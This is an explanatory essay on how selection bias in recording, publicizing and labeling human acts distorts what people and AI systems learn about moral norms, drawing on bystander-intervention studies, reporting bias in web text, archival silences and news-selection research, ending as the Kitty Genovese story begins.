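# Selection bias in learning moral norms from recorded human behavior

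## What does it mean to learn a norm from recorded examples?

People learn much of what they know about right conduct from examples they find in relatives and neighbors, the news, and stories about admirable people. AI systems also learn from examples, mostly written ones. Neither learner sees a random sample of what people do, because somebody had to record each act, and often to publicize it and call it good. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when the cases a learner sees differ systematically from the cases it draws conclusions about. A learner who ignores it may mistake rare conduct for common conduct, or treat an admirable but optional act as a duty.

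A learner, human or machine, might know about street fights only from police files, news stories, court judgments and some surveillance footage. It might try to learn from these records both whether bystanders usually help and whether they should. The records bear on the two questions differently, and a collection that works well for answering one can be nearly useless for answering the other.

### Norms, and acts that go beyond them

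*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in different situations. Most norms are unwritten, so a newcomer has to infer them from what people do and how others react. Children learn many of them without deliberate teaching. Researchers posit that two biases help: a conformity bias, which leads people to copy what most others do, and a prestige bias, which leads them to copy successful and high-ranking people. Copying the majority works only if the people a learner observes behave like most of the group.

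*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes norms about what most people do from norms about what most people approve or disapprove of. A *descriptive norm* is what people usually do in a given situation. If someone in the crowd usually tries to calm a street fight, that is a descriptive norm. An *injunctive norm* is what others expect people to do in a given situation and blame them for not doing. A plausible example is calling an ambulance for a man who lies bleeding. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of.

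Some countries write an injunctive norm of this kind into law. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) sets a penalty of up to three years in custody for failing to aid someone in immediate mortal danger when one could reasonably be expected to help. According to Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*, a German court fined people between 2,400 and 3,600 euros for failing to help. A statute is not the same as a social norm, but it is evidence of what people are expected to do, which counting how many people help cannot provide.

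Counting how often people do something can even lead to the wrong conclusion about their norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Their efforts to avoid sharing are evidence that they had a norm of sharing, but an observer who counted acts of sharing would find few and might conclude that they had no such norm.

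The answer to the descriptive question depends on whether "usually" refers to incidents or to individuals. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts and found that at least one bystander helped in about nine out of ten, although on average fewer than four of the roughly sixteen people present did. So someone usually helped in these conflicts, even though most bystanders did not.

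Some good acts fall under neither kind of norm. People praise these *supererogatory acts* but do not require them. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) takes from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. Nobody could blame him for not doing it. In a street fight, grappling with a man who holds a knife is probably supererogatory too. The category is contested. Luther and Calvin, for example, denied that anyone could do more than duty demands. Praise is also an imperfect sign that an act is supererogatory, since people praise those who do their duty despite fear and often don't praise small favors.

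News stories about the same act can support different conclusions about norms, depending on what else they include. For example, a story might describe a man who pulls an attacker off a stranger and holds him until the police come. This gives a little evidence about the descriptive norm, because it records one instance of helping. If the story also describes people's disgust at onlookers who stood filming, it is evidence about the injunctive norm. If it instead ends with the mayor giving the man a medal, the act looks supererogatory, and the medal is also evidence that his conduct was not typical.

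Cialdini and colleagues found something similar in a hospital parking garage. They either littered the floor or cleaned it, then had an assistant walk past visitors who were returning to their cars. Half the time, the assistant dropped a handbill. The researchers counted how many visitors then littered with a handbill left on their own windshield. In the littered garage, 54% of those who saw the assistant litter did so, compared with 32% of those who had not. In the clean garage, the figures were 6% and 14%. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but the interaction between them is. The researchers think the falling handbill drew people's eyes to the floor, where they could see what most people did. A written account of one act usually lacks comparable evidence of how most people behave.

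### From the street to the training set

Suppose two men are about to fight outside a bar, and a woman steps between them and talks one of them into going home, so nobody is hurt. A learner who wasn't there can learn from what she did only if it passes three filters.

The *recording filter* determines which acts leave a record. A camera may cover the street, but somebody has to save the footage. For *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists* (2021), Ejbye-Ernst, Lindegaard and Bernasco worked with camera operators in Amsterdam who routinely recorded violent conflicts, and had to instruct them to record nonviolent ones too. Under the operators' ordinary practice, no footage of the woman would have survived, because she succeeded. If she had failed, the police might have opened a file, but official documents seldom describe what third parties did, and the people fighting often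 have trouble remembering that anyone else was there.

If an operator does save the clip, it stays on a city server unless a reporter hears of it and an editor decides to run it, which never happens for most clips. This selection by reporters and editors is the *publicity filter*, and it determines which recorded acts become widely known.

The *labeling filter* determines which acts people call exemplary. A headline writer may call the woman a hero, a prize committee may honor her, or a paid annotator may tick a box marked "good." She is then an *exemplar*, a person or act that others hold up as a model to imitate. This step is easy to miss in everyday English because "example" can mean either an instance of something or a model to follow. The order of the filters can also vary, as when a prize leads to news coverage.

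Finally, somebody assembles a training set, the collection from which an AI system learns, out of whatever has survived.

Heckman (1990), in *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, describes the general problem as the distorted picture of a population that results from any sampling rule other than a simple random one. He adds that the rule may come from the people who draw the sample, the people under study, or both. Both affect the record of street fights, since an editor chooses among stories and a helper who leaves before anyone asks her name removes herself. The record is biased when an act's chance of being included depends on what the learner wants to know, such as whether anyone helped and how the fight ended. If acts were dropped purely by chance, the record would be smaller but still representative on average.

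### Three ways an AI system takes norms from examples

In imitation learning, engineers give a system demonstrations, which are records of what someone did in a situation, and the system adjusts until it acts as the demonstrator did. A variant called inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would explain the demonstrator's actions. The demonstrations don't include a judgment of whether the person acted well. Any approval is implied only by the choice of demonstrator, so a system that imitates the bystanders in a set of clips will copy the ones who stood still along with the rest.

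*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) lists three drawbacks of learning from demonstrations: the lessons carry over poorly to new contexts, collecting enough demonstrations takes time, and people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. The last is a problem for learning norms because many norms are prohibitions, and footage of a man declining to join a fight looks much like footage of a man doing nothing.

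When a system is trained on labeled situations, each example pairs a short description of conduct with a judgment, and the system learns to predict the judgment for new descriptions. Frazier and colleagues took both the descriptions and the judgments from a children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. For other stories they used paid annotators, and two of their choices show how a label can differ from its apparent meaning. They asked the annotators to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in context, which is close to asking about the descriptive norm. They also discarded items on which the annotators disagreed, which cut one collection from 900 plot events to 555 and removed the cases where opinion was most divided.

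A label can also be a claim only about what people think. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the moral-judgment system Delphi, states that its labels mean "people think abandoning babies is bad," not that abandoning babies is bad. The paper also cites research finding that people are more likely to say one should avoid an act if they believe most others try to avoid it. If so, annotators who get their sense of what is common from the news can give sincere moral judgments that are skewed in the same way as the news.

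Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nobody has to mark the passages that concern conduct. An example is any piece of writing in which people act or react to one another, such as a crime report, a novel, a statute or a quarrel on a forum. The text mixes accounts of what people did with judgments of it, and frequently discussed subjects influence the model more than those people seldom mention. Developers then usually train the model further on demonstrations of good answers and on human ratings.

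Text contains a great deal of information about injunctive norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had models estimate how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behavior and place, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 human participants did, and three other models from 2025 each beat at least 96% of them. But the models' errors were systematic and correlated with one another. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people rated it 6.4. This may be because reading in church is so ordinary that people rarely write about it, though that is only a guess.

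Text prediction may also blend what people do with what they approve of. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, such as hours of television in a day, then for the ideal amount, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the spontaneous numbers were near three whatever the question (GPT-4 gave 3.7 for calories in a day), and since the ideal was usually below the average, a small default number would fall on the ideal side anyway. Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing," is more convincing. They gave GPT-4 100 people's glubbing hours, each with a grade. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous answers shifted toward the hours with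 better grades.

Trained models differ in how well they separate what people do from what people should do. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 cases, each with two equally qualified people from different demographic groups, and asked who was likely to get the better outcome and who should get it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally much more often when asked who should get the better outcome than when asked who was likely to, with an average difference in rates of 0.55. For GPT-5.5 the difference was slightly negative, at −0.14, and close to zero when the researchers removed an instruction to pick one person. A model that does not separate the two questions may answer "do bystanders help?" as if the user had asked whether they should.

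### Accurate records that mislead

Selection bias is different from falsehood, though the two are easy to confuse. After the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964, the press reported that 38 bystanders had watched for half an hour without helping. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins examined archive material and found no evidence that there were 38 witnesses, that they watched the murder, or that they remained inactive. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, mentions a sworn statement by a former police officer, who was a 15-year-old witness, that his father phoned the police. A learner misled by the story of the 38 needs that story corrected, because adding more cases would not make it any more accurate.

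Prejudice among annotators is also different from selection bias. For example, annotators might read about two men who did the same thing in a fight and call the white man protective and the Black man aggressive. The facts are right and both cases are in the collection, but the labels are unfair. Researchers can detect this prejudice by holding a case fixed and changing only who is in it, which is how Bhargava and colleagues built their pairs. This method cannot detect selection bias because it works only on cases researchers already have.

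Selection bias can mislead a learner even when every entry in a record is true and every verdict fair. In *The Helpful Bystander*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) discuss a study of 500 police case files on public assaults and point out that such files leave out fights that never came to police attention because a bystander had already ended them. A learner who reads all 500 files will therefore tend to underestimate how often people help, and probably how well their help works.

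Selected recordings can also make intervention look more common than it is. Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues collected footage of 165 situations in Amsterdam to study whether people who step into a fight become more or less aggressive as it goes on. They kept the 46 situations that had usable footage and at least one person who intervened twice in a row. That rule made sense for their question, but a learner who mistook the 46 clips for a representative sample of street fights would conclude that somebody always steps in.

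## Which human acts leave a record?

Almost everything people do leaves no record. The *recording rate* of a kind of act is the probability that an act of that kind is recorded. These rates differ enormously, partly because people seldom write down what they expect their readers to know already.

### What people bother to write down

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to give machines common sense by extracting general facts from text. Many assumed that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) questioned that assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, and called the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them *reporting bias*. Knext, an extraction program, derived "a person may have eyes" almost a million times, but "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times.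 Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, once yielded the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in it from earlier times were famous.

Gordon and Van Durme also looked up words for human acts in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "hugged" only 610,040 times, though hugs must vastly outnumber murders. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. People inhale and exhale equally often, but "inhaled" appeared 984,613 times, almost six times as often as "exhaled" at 168,985. Perhaps writers mention inhaling more because people can inhale smoke or poison, while exhaling rarely has consequences.

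Two habits of communication explain much of what gets recorded. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also talk about what matters to them. A report on a forest fire will mention the homes it destroyed and the people it killed, even if such losses are unsurprising, but probably not the chipmunks it killed. Rarity alone is not enough for an act to be recorded, since people also leave out unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.

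Much decent conduct, like waiting one's turn or returning a borrowed pen, is expected and trivial. People may therefore write very little about someone following a norm that nearly everyone follows. Breaches of the same norm are surprising and often matter to somebody, so a much larger share of them is recorded.

For a few kinds of event, the true frequency is known and can be compared with the number of mentions. Gordon and Van Durme cite official figures of 4,341,688 car crashes, 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in the United States in 2006. Dividing their counts of mentions in web text by these figures gives about 0.4 mentions per car crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. One disaster can produce thousands of mentions, and the text covers other years and countries, so these ratios are not recording rates. But these complications apply to all three kinds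 of crash and are unlikely to explain such a large gap between cars and planes.

Counts of words are still only rough evidence about acts. "Murdered" turns up in novels and in complaints about bad singing, and "was late" can describe a train or the hour. Someone who hugged a friend may write "gave her a hug," which a search for "hugged" misses. Gordon and Van Durme report from their own work that Knext derived the claim that pigs may fly from the idiom "when pigs fly," and that websites repeat the same song lyrics over and over. Counts also depend on genre, since sports pages report games far more thoroughly than crimes.

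The size of the bias also depends heavily on the counting method, although its direction is the same in the raw text and the extracted claims. In the raw text, "murdered" was 4.7 times as common as "hugged." Among the claims Knext extracted, murder was only 1.5 times as common as hugging, partly because the program discarded claims about murder that did not mention a victim. For punctuality, the gap was wider among the extracted claims, with 31,168 about being late and 14 about being on time.

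Ordinary conduct leaves indirect traces. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily, even though it describes an exception. Similarly, a complaint that someone failed to help implies that the writer expected them to. Such remarks are better evidence of what the writer expected than of how often people meet that expectation, so text may be a better source for injunctive norms than for descriptive ones.

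### How often do bystanders help?

Street fights offer a rare chance to compare different kinds of records, because researchers have used several to study whether anyone helped. *Situational Factors in Disputes Leading to Criminal Violence* (Felson and Steadman, 1983) used official data on homicides and assaults. *Third-Party Involvement in Violent Crime, 1993-99* (Planty, 2002) used a large American survey of crime victims. Philpot and colleagues used surveillance footage, and they also cite a later study of police files and two studies in which researchers observed conflicts in bars. The share of cases in which someone helped ranges from about one in ten to nine in ten across these studies.

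| Kind of record | Cases | What counted as help | Share of cases with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data, 1983 | 159 homicides and assaults that led to imprisonment | A bystander tried to mediate | 10.8% |
| Observation in bars, 1999 and 2013 | Barroom assaults | A bystander tried to calm things | 26.2% to 39.5% |
| Victim survey, 1993–99 | Violent crimes with a third party present | The victim said the third party helped | 36% |
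| Police files, 2017 | 500 public assaults | At least one bystander intervened | 73.8% |
| Surveillance footage, 2019 | 219 public conflicts | At least one bystander did something calming or helpful | 90.9% |

The lowest figure comes from the most heavily selected sample. Every case that Felson and Steadman studied ended with someone in prison, so a mediator who stopped a fight before anyone was hurt could not appear in their sample. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 155 incidents, they found that third parties were more likely to join in as antagonists than to mediate, and that mediation did not seem to affect whether the victim died. Neither finding is good evidence about how well mediation works, because the sample leaves out the fights in which mediation worked best.

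The police files from 2017 have a milder version of this problem. Suppose bystanders help in 90 of 100 fights, and the police open a file on 20% of those fights and 60% of the other 10. That makes 18 files with help and 6 without, so bystanders help in 75% of the files, close to the 73.8% in the real ones. A roughly threefold difference in recording rates would therefore be enough to explain the gap between the 2017 files and the footage. For the same kind of bias to lower the footage figure to 10.8%, fights without help would have to be more than eighty times as likely to enter the data as fights with help. That is hard to believe, so other differences between the studies probably matter too.

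One difference is whether anyone was there to help. Felson and Steadman did not restrict their sample to public places, and some of their incidents probably had no bystanders. According to Planty, a third party was present at about two-thirds of violent crimes, but at only 36% of those between intimate partners and 29% of rapes and sexual assaults. The people fighting in the surveillance clips, by contrast, usually had a crowd around them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by about 1.1. Help will therefore be more common on a busy street than in a private home, even if the people on the street are no kinder.

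The studies also define help differently. Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures and touches, blocking contact between the antagonists, pulling an aggressor away, consoling a victim, and giving practical help to someone who was hurt. Including consolation made the definition broader but probably did little to inflate the result, since it was the only form of help in just one of 85 randomly chosen clips. The definition was narrow in other respects. The footage had no sound, so a bystander who only shouted "calm down" did not count. Philpot and colleagues also excluded anyone who intervened aggressively, although Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues note that interventions range from soft gestures to joining the fight on one side.

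"Bystander" is also a broad category. In the video study it meant everyone except the two people initially in conflict, so it included their friends. In a separate study of footage from Copenhagen, Liebst and colleagues found that a social tie to someone in the conflict explained who intervened better than gender or the number of people present did. The 90.9% is therefore not the rate at which strangers help strangers. The American survey used an even broader category, in which a third party could be a police officer, another victim or someone asleep. But victims in that survey were asked whether the third party's actions had helped, so a well-meant attempt that achieved nothing would not have counted.

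The video study sampled conflicts unusually carefully. City camera operators in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster were told to film every public conflict they noticed, from animated disagreements to serious violence. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept those showing a conflict between at least two people in an inner-city area, with usable footage and few or no gaps. They dropped robberies, traffic accidents and conflicts where police or paramedics were already present at the start. This left 95 clips from the United Kingdom, 63 from the Netherlands and 61 from South Africa. The rate of help did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people feel much less safe in central Cape Town than in the other two cities.

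An operator had to notice a conflict before filming it. A quarrel that a friend ends in ten seconds is easy to miss, while a longer one is easier to spot and gives bystanders more time to step in. The footage may therefore leave out some quick, successful interventions and some brief fights that nobody had time to stop, and it is unclear which omission matters more. The cameras also covered mainly nightlife and business districts, where many bystanders had probably been drinking. They did not cover the townships around Cape Town, which have more public crime, and the researchers caution that they can say little about other settings, such as sports events or campuses.

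Police files contain more serious violence than the footage does, but this probably doesn't explain why they show bystanders helping less often. Parks, Osgood and colleagues concluded in *Third Party Involvement in Barroom Conflicts* (2013) that third parties respond to the perceived danger of serious harm. If so, greater severity should raise the rate of help in police files. Bystanders may well also behave differently in different types of assault. The University of Copenhagen's *From a Single Punch to Weapon Use* (2025) describes an analysis of 500 police-reported assaults that found five types, including a familiar nightlife type and another with extreme violence.

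The barroom figures are the hardest to explain by selection, because the observers were there in person and did not depend on anyone calling the police. Philpot and colleagues think that people who watch a chaotic fight as it happens miss much of what bystanders do, and that earlier studies therefore underestimated help. This is plausible because a video coder can replay a scene. But bars also differ from streets, and none of these studies compared two kinds of record of the same fights. How the fights were recorded very likely accounts for some of the spread between 10.8% and 90.9%, but nobody can tell how much from these figures alone.

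### Silences in the archive

Historians face the same problem and cannot go back to record what was missed. Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people create sources, when institutions assemble them into archives, when someone draws on them to tell a story, and when people decide in retrospect what was significant. The recording filter consists mostly of the first two. Trouillot warns that the four moments overlap in practice and are tools for analysis, not a description of how any particular history came about.

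Archivists and historians call a gap in the surviving documents an archival silence. Trouillot's examples show that a silence can arise from ordinary procedure, without a cover-up. In one example, a sports commentator ignores the players on the bench. If he described everything that happened, nobody could follow the game.

Caribbean planters' records of the people they enslaved undercount births, because planters and overseers often did not enter a baby who seemed unlikely to survive. They could add the child later if it lived past a certain age. According to Trouillot, this was practical bookkeeping rather than concealment or carelessness about births, which affected the planters' future supply of labor. A historian who took the registers at face value would underestimate infant mortality, because whether a birth was entered depended on whether the child lived.

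What survives also depends on who could write, and in which language. Most of the letters and proclamations that historians use as primary sources on the Haitian Revolution are in French, and so are almost all of its first published memoirs and histories. Even when Trouillot was writing in the 1990s, most Haitians were illiterate and spoke only Haitian Creole. Archivists then select again when they decide whose papers to keep and how to organize them. Someone who left no papers may still appear in the archive, but only in the words of other people, often employers, officials or enemies.

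Some acts leave few traces no matter who performs them. People who act in secret usually try not to create evidence. Someone who hides a fugitive has good reason to burn any letters about it, and if the plan works, there will be no arrest or trial records. Secret cruelty is hard to document for the same reason.

The presence of a witness makes little difference to whether the police learn of a violent crime. In the American survey, they learned of 41% of violent crimes when the victim was alone with the offender and 44% when a third party was there. Police files would therefore have missed what the third parties did in most of the crimes where they were present.

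Failure can make an act less or more likely to be recorded. People often have little to write about when an attempt fails. In Gordon and Van Durme's web text, "won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners. But a failed attempt to stop a fight is more likely to be recorded than a successful one, because violence leaves traces and a peaceful ending usually doesn't. Trouillot lists dead bodies among the concrete traces of the past, along with buildings, censuses and diaries.

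### The case of Colonel Sans Souci

Trouillot's main example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an officer in the Haitian Revolution. In August 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began an uprising that ended slavery there and led to Haiti's independence in 1804. Sans Souci, himself enslaved and probably from the Congo, was commanding a rebel camp within months. He first appears in writing in the account of a French official captured by the rebels, who spent one night at the camp. The official called him "a very bad lot" and recorded little else.

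In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to restore slavery. Several leading Black generals joined the French, among them Henry Christophe, Sans Souci's superior. Sans Souci seems to have done the same, for less than a month. Trouillot knows of no document that records his submission, and infers it because the French referred to him by his colonial rank. In July the French commander secretly ordered his arrest, but Sans Souci deserted with most of his troops before anyone could carry it out. For months, neither the French nor the generals who had joined them could dislodge him from the northern mountains. The French lost 400 men in a single day of one offensive against him.

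When the generals changed sides again that fall, Sans Souci refused to serve under them. He argued that his unconditional resistance to the French freed him from obeying his former superiors, and he regarded Christophe as a traitor. He eventually agreed to negotiate and came to a meeting at Christophe's headquarters with only a small guard. Christophe's soldiers killed him there with bayonets.

General Rochambeau, who took over command of the French army during the war, kept papers that historians still use. They contain more than fifty entries about Fressinet, a fairly minor French general, and eleven about Christophe. There is one about Sans Souci, who forced both the French and their allies to change tactics. The number of entries doesn't reflect military importance or success, since the French lost the war.

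Some of this imbalance is unsurprising. A French commander's papers will contain a great deal about French officers, regardless of who mattered most in the field. Nobody had to suppress anything for Sans Souci to end up with a single entry. But a learner that treats the number of entries as a measure of importance will still be misled.

The imbalance also affects what a learner can find out about norms. Sans Souci and Christophe disagreed about whether soldiers owe obedience to commanders who joined the enemy and then came back. Christophe left letters, a portrait and several monuments, but historians know of no image of Sans Souci and have only a few of his stated positions. Most of the thousands who fought in this war left even less evidence of what they thought. If many of them shared Sans Souci's view, the surviving documents would give little sign of it.

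Missing documents are only part of the explanation. The basic facts about Sans Souci have been in print since the late eighteenth century, but until the 1980s writers mostly mentioned him in passing, often without his rank or first name. Trouillot concludes that finding more sources is useful but does not by itself produce a better history. Christophe, who later became king, built a palace near where his soldiers had killed Sans Souci and called it Sans Souci. Several foreign writers assumed that he had borrowed the name from Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. Even the French general Pamphile de Lacroix, whose memoirs describe a conversation he had with Christophe about the colonel, named the palace sixty pages later without noting the connection.

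## Which recorded acts become widely known?

Sans Souci was on record but stayed obscure because few writers chose to tell his story. For recent events, reporters and editors make most of these choices. Researchers can study their choices fairly directly because police forces and government agencies sometimes keep a fuller list of the same events.

### How newsrooms choose

A newspaper or broadcast has limited room for news, which journalists call the news hole. Its size on a given day hardly depends on what happens in the world. An event's chance of appearing therefore depends partly on what else happened that day, as Oliver and Maney (2000) point out in *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*. A march that would be covered on a slow news day may be left out on the day of a plane crash.

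The standard criteria journalism students learn for judging whether an event is worth reporting include how many people it affects, how dramatic or unusual it is, whether it involves conflict, and how recent and close to home it is. Everyday considerate acts, such as returning a neighbor's ladder, meet few of these criteria.

Newsroom routines also affect which acts become widely known. Oliver and Maney cite the sociologist Todd Gitlin, who argued that crime reporters shaped the coverage of protests in the early 1960s. Their regular assignment was the police station, where they checked the day's arrests, so a typical story opened with the number of people arrested. They would have found nothing there about a march without arrests.

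Oliver and Maney's study covered public events in Madison, the capital of Wisconsin. Protests about issues before the state legislature got the most coverage. Among events on the same type of issue, protests got less coverage while the legislature was in session, and ceremonies and speeches got more. Coverage of other protests also varied so much from year to year that it distorted the apparent rise and fall of protest, so someone counting newspaper stories could have mistaken an increase in coverage for an increase in protest.

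### Checking the news against a fuller list

In *Images of Protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the *New York Times*, in the *Washington Post* and on three national television networks. They modeled how a demonstration's form, context and purpose affected its chance of coverage. The two strongest predictors were the demonstration's estimated size and whether the media were already paying attention to its subject. Television coverage seemed to depend more on this existing attention in 1991 than in 1982.

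Most demonstrations in Washington got no news coverage. A draft of *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) puts the share that were covered at roughly 2%. The published abstract gives only "a small proportion," so the 2% is best treated as a rough figure. According to the draft, a large proportion of the demonstrations concerned American intervention in Latin America, but only eight of those got coverage. A learner who relied on the news would have had little idea how often people protested about it.

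Martin (2005), in *Addressing the Selection Bias in Media Coverage of Strikes*, similarly compared coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Daily Labor Report* with government data, which served as the full list of strikes. The *Daily Labor Report* is written for industry and labor leaders and earns its money from subscriptions instead of advertising. Both papers were more likely to cover strikes that were larger, longer or more disruptive. The *Times* was also more likely to cover strikes in its own region and in industries that affect consumers. But the two papers' choices were similar overall, which suggests that advertising and a mass audience explain only a small part of the selection.

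*The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) reports that newspapers in Madison and four Swiss cities covered close to half of all events, so Washington may be unusual. Protests are so routine there that another march has little news value.

A low rate of coverage is a problem because the events that make the news are not typical. Earl and colleagues find that coverage is more likely when an event involves violence, counterdemonstrators, police or even sound equipment, though researchers disagree about whether these patterns are stable enough to correct for. More recently, Scientific American's *Here's Why the News Didn't Tell You What Protesters Really Wanted* cited research by ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence and protest, which found that 97% of protests in the United States about the war in Gaza were peaceful. News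 coverage tends to ignore peaceful protests, so someone who relied only on the news would probably guess a much lower figure, and might conclude that fighting with the police is a normal part of protesting.

### How the news describes what it covers

*Description bias* is distortion in how the news reports an event, as distinct from whether it covers the event. A story can get the facts wrong, or get them right but mislead by what it emphasizes. Earl and colleagues conclude that newspapers are fairly accurate about the "hard news" of a protest, meaning basic facts such as when and where it took place. Misleading emphasis is harder to measure.

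Smith and colleagues had coders read 635 news reports on the Washington demonstrations and judge whether each was mainly about the event or the issue behind it. The coders classed 34% as mainly about the event ("episodic"), 24% as mainly about the issue ("thematic") and 41% as a mixture. Reports were more episodic when there had been arrests, violence or a counterdemonstration. Demonstrators who provoke a confrontation to get into the news may therefore draw attention to the confrontation rather than to their issue.

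Little of this was due to hostility toward protesters. According to The Communication Initiative's *From Protest to Agenda Building*, a summary of the published study, 73% of the stories were neutral, 21% leaned toward the protesters and 6% toward the authorities. Television covered only 17% of the protests that got any coverage, but its reports were more thematic than those in newspapers. Stories that relied on protesters for information gave less space to the issues than stories that relied on officials or experts.

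The framing matters for norms because it affects whom people blame. Smith and colleagues describe field experiments in which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that people usually held individuals responsible for a problem after episodic coverage and pointed to wider causes after thematic coverage. Suppose one report describes a man who walked past someone lying on the pavement, and another describes the same incident but adds that the local shelter had closed. Both can be accurate, but a learner is more likely to take the first as a story about a man who failed in his duty.

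### What a well-meaning outlet would report

Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) show in *What is Newsworthy?* that even an outlet without greed or prejudice, one that cares only about its readers, would report selectively. Their example is a weather report that gives equal attention to snowy and sunny days in Los Angeles, which nobody would want.

In their model, the outlet learns the outcome of an event, while the reader has only a prior belief about how likely each outcome was. If the outlet reports the outcome, the reader does whatever is best given the truth. Otherwise, the reader does whatever seemed best beforehand. Reading a report also places a burden on the reader, such as the time it takes, and this burden varies from one occasion to the next. The outlet publishes when the report would improve the reader's result by at least as much as the burden of reading it.

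Armona and colleagues prove that under any policy of this kind, the probability of a report rises with a *proper scoring rule*. Statisticians use such rules to grade forecasts, with a higher score for a worse forecast. Here the score measures how far an event departs from what the reader expected. The one they use in practice is

S(F, ω) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ ω))² dx

where ω is what happened, F(x) is the probability that the reader gave to an outcome of x or less, and 1(x ≥ ω) equals one when x is at least ω and zero otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, this comes down to the square of the probability that the reader gave to the wrong answer.

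Applying this to street fights takes some extra assumptions. Suppose readers correctly believe that somebody helps in 90% of fights, about the rate in the surveillance footage, and that the chance of a story is equal to the score. A fight in which somebody helped scores 0.1², or 0.01. A fight in which nobody helped scores 0.9², or 0.81. Out of 1,000 fights, the outlet would be expected to publish these stories:

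| | Somebody helped | Nobody helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 900 | 100 |
| Fights with a story | 9 | 81 |
| Fights without a story | 891 | 19 |

At least one bystander helped in 90% of the fights but in only 10% of the news stories about them. Every story is true, and the outlet's only motive is to be useful. A learner who treated the stories as a representative sample would still get the descriptive norm wrong, concluding that bystanders rarely help.

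A reader who knows the reporting policy can draw much more accurate conclusions. If that reader knows of a fight but finds no story about it, the chance that somebody helped is 891 out of 910, or about 98%. The reader can also recover the original totals by dividing the number of stories of each kind by its reporting rate, which gives 9 / 0.01 = 900 fights where somebody helped and 81 / 0.81 = 100 where nobody did. Both calculations require knowing the two reporting rates and assume that the outlet learned about every fight. Real newsrooms never hear of most fights, which may be the only reason a fight has no story.

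Many readers probably don't draw conclusions from a lack of news coverage. Armona and colleagues assume in their model that readers infer nothing from it, and cite an experiment by Benjamin Enke in which many participants failed to draw such inferences. When the researchers let readers in the model learn from missing coverage, the model's fit to actual news coverage tended to get slightly worse. Investors may be an exception, since other economists have developed and tested a model in which investors learn from the absence of news about a company.

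Armona and colleagues tested their model on how the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news covered the stock market, unemployment, rain and snow, and American military casualties from 1968 to 2013. As the model predicts, the networks were more likely to cover the stock market after a very large gain or loss, but less so when prices had already been swinging widely. The networks also seemed at first to favor bad news about unemployment over good news, and casualties in Iraq over those in Afghanistan. Both biases shrank greatly once the researchers accounted for how surprising each piece of news was. The study did not cover everyday conduct, so applying its result to helping or cheating is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

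The model also implies that what counts as news depends on what readers expect. If readers believed that people help in only 10% of fights, the same policy would produce 729 stories about helpers and one about a fight in which nobody helped. Frequent stories about strangers helping may therefore mean that readers expect little help from strangers.

### The murder of Kitty Genovese

The most famous news story about bystanders is about the murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, on March 13, 1964. Winston Moseley attacked her near her apartment building when she came home from work shortly after three in the morning, and killed her. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 "respectable, law-abiding citizens" had watched for more than half an hour as a killer stabbed her in three separate attacks. Only one of them called the police, according to the paper, and by then she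 was dead. Part of the headline read "Apathy at Stabbing of Queens Woman Shocks Inspector."

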